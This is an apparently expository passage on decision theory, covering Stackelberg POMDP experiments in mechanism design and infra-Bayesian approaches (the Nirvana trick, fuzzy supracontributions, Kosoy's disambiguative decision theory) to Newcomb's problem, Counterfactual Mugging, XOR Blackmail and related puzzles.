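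The 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* drops the requirement that followers reach a best response. The leader optimises against whatever the specified learning procedure produces, which brings the method closer to a general dependence function. In one experiment, the leader sells a single item to one of two buyers, deciding whom to approach first and at what price. Each buyer may first send one of two messages. In the simplest case, all 25 training runs found a rule that gave the item to whoever valued it most, for an average value of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for the best possible rule without messages. When each buyer had six possible valuations, no run reached the maximum, but the runs' best results still averaged more than any rule without messages could achieve.

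In a second experiment, an online platform decides which of two sellers to display. It sees their prices but cannot observe their costs. The sellers set prices by Q-learning, which can lead them to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The experiment measures consumer surplus, the value buyers get from the products minus what they pay.

| Display rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
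| Best policy from a random search | 0.464 |
| Best fixed price cap | 0.643 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Best rule that rewards undercutting within set limits | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |

The learned rules did 8.4% better than the fixed cap on average, but five of the 25 runs did worse than the cap, and a simple hand-designed rule did better than the learned rules' average. The best learned rule scored 0.755. It differed from the hand-designed rule only when the sellers' prices were unequal. This difference changed what the sellers earned while exploring and led them more reliably to low prices. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether this advantage would hold if the sellers learned differently.

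## Treating the prediction as an unknown fact, with a penalty for mismatch

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner treats the forecast as a fixed but unknown fact, and so takes both boxes. An agent can treat the forecast the same way and still take only one box if it assigns infinite reward to any act that contradicts the forecast and judges each policy by its worst case.

The method comes from infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. As adamShimi explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as groundwork for a theory of learning when the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent plans as if an adversary, called Murphy, will pick the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. Murphy therefore won't pick options that give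 the agent the infinite reward.

### One environment for each prediction

Kosoy and Appel call the infinitely rewarding outcome Nirvana, and the method is known as the *Nirvana trick*. It has five steps.

1. List every deterministic policy that the predictor might expect.
2. For each one, write down an ordinary environment in which the predictor has already expected that policy and responded to it.
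3. In each environment, send the agent to Nirvana as soon as it does something that the expected policy would not have done.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each of the agent's policies in each environment.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest.

For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
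|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. In each environment the prediction is already fixed, and an act affects only what happens after it. The worst-case values in the last column equal the ex ante values of the two policies.

The same method works for an unreliable predictor, because its errors can be included in the environments as chance events. For the predictor who is right 75% of the time, each policy's worst-case value again equals its ex ante value. Nirvana depends on the expected policy, not on the contents of the box, so a two-boxer who happens to find the million has not contradicted anything.

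### Why an infinite reward excludes a prediction

Infinite rewards usually make a decision theory unusable. If the agent gave each prediction a probability of one half and averaged, both policies would have infinite expected value and it could not choose between them. Worst-case choice avoids this problem because it scores each policy by the minimum of its row, and an infinite entry is never the minimum when the row also has a finite one. Every row has a finite entry for the correct prediction, which the agent never contradicts. The agent therefore has no reason to pursue Nirvana, whose only effect is to remove wrong predictions from the comparison.

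Any positive probability of contradicting the prediction is enough, because an infinite reward then has infinite expected value. A large finite reward R is less dependable because it adds only q × R to the expected value, where q is the probability that the agent contradicts the prediction. If q is tiny, the mistaken environment may still be the worst one.

Worst-case choice alone would not lead to one-boxing. A causal theorist would fill the two infinite cells with $0 for one-boxing when the box is empty and $1,001,000 for two-boxing when it is full. The worst cases would then be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. The trick works by overwriting those two cells, which doesn't misstate the value of anything that happens, because neither case ever occurs with a perfect predictor. But the agent doesn't expect to receive an infinite reward. Its reason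 to leave $1,000 behind is that taking the money would make the forecast wrong, and a causal theorist already denies that this is a reason. Like the first move, the trick gives a causal theorist a weaker reason to one-box than the argument from copies does.

### Removing probability instead

In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a contradiction removes probability instead of bringing a reward. The agent minimises a loss between 0 and 1, and its uncertainty consists of *contributions*. A contribution θ assigns a non-negative number to each outcome x, and these numbers add up to at most 1:

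Σ θ(x) ≤ 1

An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution with no missing mass. One can interpret missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. The missing mass adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome.

The agent's belief is a set Θ of contributions, called a *supracontribution*. The set must contain zero and be closed and convex, and if it contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one. The expected loss is the largest that any member gives:

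E_Θ[L] = max Σ θ(x) × L(x), over all θ in Θ

For example, in Counterfactual Mugging, the agent gets $10,000 on tails if it is willing to pay $100 on heads. The losses are 0 for gaining $10,000, about 0.990 for getting nothing, and 1 for losing $100.

| | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
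| Refuse on heads | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays, whereas CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. The two mismatched cells contain only the tails branch, because on heads the agent contradicts the prediction and that half of the probability disappears.

An agent that has seen heads might be tempted to keep its $100. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by carrying forward the losses from branches that did not occur. After heads, the environment in which the predictor expected refusal still includes a fixed loss of 0.495 from tails, and the one in which it expected payment includes a fixed loss of 0. Adding these to the losses on heads gives the same worst cases as in the table, 0.5 and 0.990. (The full rule also rescales the numbers, which does not affect the choice.) Kosoy and Appel prove in general that an agent updating this way never disagrees with its original ranking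 of policies. However, the rule assumes that tails still matters after the coin has landed heads, so someone who disagrees with that will not accept it.

The method also gives the ex ante optimal answer when CDT is right and EDT is wrong. In XOR Blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner sends a letter if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it, but paying has no effect on the termites. Owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and owners who would refuse lose $10,000. On the scale from 0 to 1, the worst cases are 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses.

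### Formally causal, pseudocausal and stable problems

In 2025, Kosoy set out a framework that makes it possible to say when this method finds the ex ante optimal policy. Let Ω be the set of possible outcomes, each including everything the agent sees and does. Let Ω_π be the outcomes compatible with policy π, those in which the agent never acts differently from π. Let ν(π) be the probability distribution over outcomes for an agent who has policy π, with the predictor's response included. The ex ante expected loss is

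V(π) = Σ ν(π)(x) × L(x)

Kosoy uses the policy with the lowest V as the benchmark and identifies it with the recommendation of functional decision theory.

The worst-case agent does not know which ν(π′) describes the world. It evaluates π by deleting the outcomes that are incompatible with π and taking the worst of what remains:

D(π) = max over π′ of Σ ν(π′)(x) × L(x), counting only x in Ω_π

Kosoy calls this *disambiguative decision theory* because the agent starts with a belief that is ambiguous about its own policy and removes the ambiguity by deleting outcomes. D(π) is never lower than V(π), since π′ = π is one of the options, so the method can make a policy look worse than it is but never better.

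Three conditions limit how much D and V can differ. The *support* of a distribution, written supp, is the set of outcomes that have positive probability under it.

| A problem is | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Formally causal | Any two policies give the same probability to every outcome compatible with both | ν(π)(x) = ν(π′)(x) for all x in Ω_π ∩ Ω_π′ |
| Pseudocausal | If everything that can happen under π is compatible with π′, the two policies have the same distribution | supp ν(π) ⊆ Ω_π′ implies ν(π) = ν(π′) |
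| Stable | Some optimal policy π* is such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π* is optimal too | supp ν(π) ⊆ Ω_π* implies V(π) = V(π*) |

Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal. If all the outcomes possible under π are compatible with π′, then π′ gives them the same probabilities. These add up to 1, so π and π′ have the same distribution. Every pseudocausal problem is stable, because two policies with the same distribution have the same expected loss.

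In a formally causal problem, D equals V, so the agent finds the best policy at once. A wrong prediction can only reproduce part of what the agent's real policy would produce, so any loss it reproduces is no greater than the loss from the real policy.

Surprisingly, Newcomb's problem is formally causal, because no outcome is compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing. What the agent sees and does is the same as with a machine that pays $1,000,000 for pressing one button and $1,000 for pressing another. Even a simple trial-and-error learner would learn to one-box if it played this version repeatedly. The learners in Bell and colleagues' experiments learned to two-box because the predictor matched their action probabilities rather than their individual acts.

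Disambiguative decision theory needs only the distributions ν(π). To get CDT's answer from the same description, the modeller has to add the agent's beliefs about which policy it actually has and an account of what would happen if an agent with one policy followed another instead. For Newcomb's problem, the usual account is that a one-boxer who took both boxes would get $1,001,000. EDT also requires the agent's beliefs about its own policy, and it then gives no answer in situations to which those beliefs assign probability zero.

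The absent-minded driver's problem is also formally causal. Policies here are deterministic, so Kosoy lets the driver see a fair coin flip at each exit and act on the result. The driver can then continue with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and chooses 1/2, which has an expected payoff of 1.25. More coins would bring him closer to the best probability, 2/3. He does not need any beliefs about which exit he has reached.

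### Transparent boxes

In the version with two transparent boxes, a perfect predictor fills the larger one if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. The agent has four policies.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Ex ante value | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
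| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $0 |

The method fails here because it cannot distinguish the first policy from always two-boxing, although the first policy is worth a thousand times as much. It also ranks always one-boxing below always two-boxing. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects an agent with the first policy to take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor leaves the larger box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as expected. The agent would have proved the predictor wrong by taking only the larger box if it were full, but it never sees a full box. Since the agent never reaches Nirvana in this environment, the environment stays on the list and sets the worst case.

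The problem is not stable. The first policy is optimal, and everything that can happen to an agent who always two-boxes is compatible with that policy, but always two-boxing is not optimal.

This difficulty does not arise if the predictor responds to the other half of the policy, leaving the larger box empty if and only if it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to one-box when the box is empty and two-box when it is full, which earns $1,001,000. If the predictor mistakenly expects this agent to two-box on seeing an empty box, the agent finds the box empty and takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction. The agent therefore chooses the best policy. This problem is stable but not pseudocausal, because the outcome still depends on what the agent would do in front of an empty box that it never sees.

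The method can generally handle an agent who accepts a loss in a bad situation so that the situation never arises. It has trouble when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation so that the situation can arise, because a mistaken predictor then keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could show that the prediction was wrong.

Kosoy argues that it is unreasonable to ask an agent to handle dependence on situations of probability zero. Real agents are never certain what problem they face, and an agent in a situation it thought impossible should conclude that it had the wrong problem in mind. This is a fair defence of pseudocausality as a condition on what can be learned. But the theory gives an agent that knows the rules of the perfect-predictor version no reason to prefer an available policy worth $1,000,000. Recasting the problem with copies avoids this difficulty. When the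 predictor shows a copy a full box, the copy faces the situation that the real agent might never reach, and the copy's act there decides whether the real box is filled.

### Noise and repetition

Adding a little noise to the predictor restores the right answer, which is to one-box. Suppose the predictor also fills the box with probability ε when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing a full box. If that prediction is mistaken, the agent has probability ε of seeing a full box and contradicting it. With an infinite reward for contradicting the prediction, any ε above zero rules out the mistake. One-boxing on seeing a full box then guarantees $1,000,000, while always two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better as long as ε is below 0.999.

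Removing probability is a weaker penalty. In a single round, a mistaken prediction loses only a fraction ε of its mass, and the two policies have the same worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows that repetition breaks the tie. The agent minimises its average loss over n rounds, and a contradiction in any round removes the whole history, including the losses in earlier rounds. If the predictor is wrong in k of the rounds, an agent who one-boxes on seeing a full box and otherwise two-boxes has an expected loss of

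(1 − ε)ᵏ × (0.999k + 0.001(n − k)) / n

where 0.999 is the loss from getting $1,000 and 0.001 the loss from getting $1,000,000. For ε = 0.1, the most damaging choice of k gives these figures:

| Rounds | One-box on seeing a full box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.899 |

Kosoy's theorem generalises this. For every stable problem there is a number N such that, if the agent faces the problem at least N times and can see how earlier rounds turned out, disambiguative decision theory agrees with the policy-level optimum. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* has a version for long runs, in which the optimal worst-case loss converges to the optimal ex ante loss. (The condition that it calls pseudocausality is Kosoy's stability.)

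With finitely many policies, a short argument explains the convergence. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy π* in every round.

1. If Murphy picks a prediction that π* never contradicts, stability ensures that the expected loss in that round is still V(π*).
2. Any other prediction loses at least some fixed fraction δ of the remaining probability, and costs the agent at most 1 in that round.
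3. If Murphy picks k predictions of the second kind, at most (1 − δ)ᵏ of the probability survives. Their contribution to the average loss is therefore at most k(1 − δ)ᵏ/n.
4. Whatever k is, this is never more than about 0.37/(δn), which goes to zero as n grows.

The bound also shows why nearly unstable problems need more repetition. If a mistaken prediction has only a one-in-a-million chance of being revealed, the agent may need millions of rounds.

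The infinite-reward version has a related restriction, that very late changes in the policy must have little effect on what happens now. Kosoy and Appel use it to prove that an optimal policy exists. In repeated Newcomb's problem, the restriction allows a predictor that fills the box if it expects one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills the box only if it expects one-boxing forever.

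### The self-Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent can also play against its own counterfactual behaviour. A predictor tosses a fair coin and announces the result, and the agent then cooperates or defects. The predictor works out what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and uses that as the other player's move. With Dorothea's payoffs, always cooperating has an expected payoff of 3, always defecting 2, and cooperating on only one result 2.5. A causal reasoner defects on both results, because its act does not change what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

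The problem is pseudocausal, since both sides of the coin come up with positive probability and every part of the policy can be tested. Under the Nirvana trick, the agent cooperates straight away. Its actions have at least an even chance of contradicting any mistaken prediction about it, so the worst case for always cooperating is 3.

With missing probability, one round is not enough to separate always cooperating from cooperating only on heads. Payoffs are scaled here so that 5 is a loss of 0 and 0 is a loss of 1. Always cooperating has a loss of 0.4 if the prediction is correct. If the predictor instead expects cooperation on heads and defection on tails, the agent cooperates on heads, as expected, against a predicted defection, for a loss of 1. On tails it contradicts the prediction, which adds no loss, so the expected loss is 0.5. Cooperating only on heads has the same worst case. Over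 two rounds, one such prediction gives always cooperating a loss of ½ × (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35, and two give 0.25. Its worst case is then 0.4, the loss under a correct prediction, and the two policies no longer tie.

Repetition can also lead the agent to give up a poor policy that CDT would ratify. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees which side a coin landed on and presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent to press the same button when the coin lands on its other side, and nothing otherwise. A causal or evidential reasoner that expects itself to press C sees no reason to try A, so it can remain at $3. On a scale where $4 is a loss of 0 and $0 is a loss of 1, always pressing C has a worst-case loss of 0.25 however long the game lasts. Always pressing A has a worst-case loss of 0.5 in one round, 0.25 over two and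 about 0.17 over three, so over three rounds it does better than C by this measure.

### Adding a constant to the losses

In ordinary expected utility theory, adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change which choice is best. In disambiguative decision theory it can, because the constant is added to outcomes that happen but not to contradictions, which still count as zero.

In a single round of the self-Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs changed to 4 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, the worst-case loss is 0.5 for always cooperating and 0.4 for always defecting, so the agent defects. If 0.5 is added to every loss, the worst case is 0.75 for always cooperating and 0.9 for always defecting, so the agent cooperates. The agent's choice thus depends on where the loss scale starts, even though the game is otherwise the same. Kosoy suspects that this sensitivity is unavoidable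 because bounds on the losses matter for learning, but has not yet given an argument.

As the constant grows, contradicting the prediction becomes relatively more attractive. In the limit, a prediction counts against a policy only if the policy has no chance of contradicting it, as with the infinite reward. Kosoy calls the limiting theory *idealised disambiguative decision theory*. Adding a constant does not affect it, and its choices are ex ante optimal in every stable problem without repetition.

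Kosoy nevertheless regards the idealised theory as incompatible with learning, because it responds discontinuously to probabilities. In the noisy version of the transparent boxes, it guarantees $1,000,000 to an agent who one-boxes on seeing a full box if ε is one in a billion, but only $1,000 if ε is zero. An agent could not learn for certain which of these it faced from any finite amount of experience. Kosoy and Appel had earlier proposed labelling some contradictions as possible even when their probability is zero. An infinitesimal chance of Nirvana then still rules out a mistaken prediction, so the agent one-boxes even with a perfect predictor. This gives the right policy, but only because the modeller has decided in advance which impossible events count.

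All these comparisons use the ex ante optimum as the standard, and Kosoy shares the doubt that functional decision theory gives that optimum a clear meaning. Kosoy's alternative test is whether an agent would ever gain by binding itself beforehand. An evidential reasoner gains by binding itself to refuse in XOR Blackmail, and a causal reasoner gains by binding itself to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Under the idealised theory, the agent never needs to bind itself in a pseudocausal problem, because it always has an optimal policy that doesn't involve binding itself.
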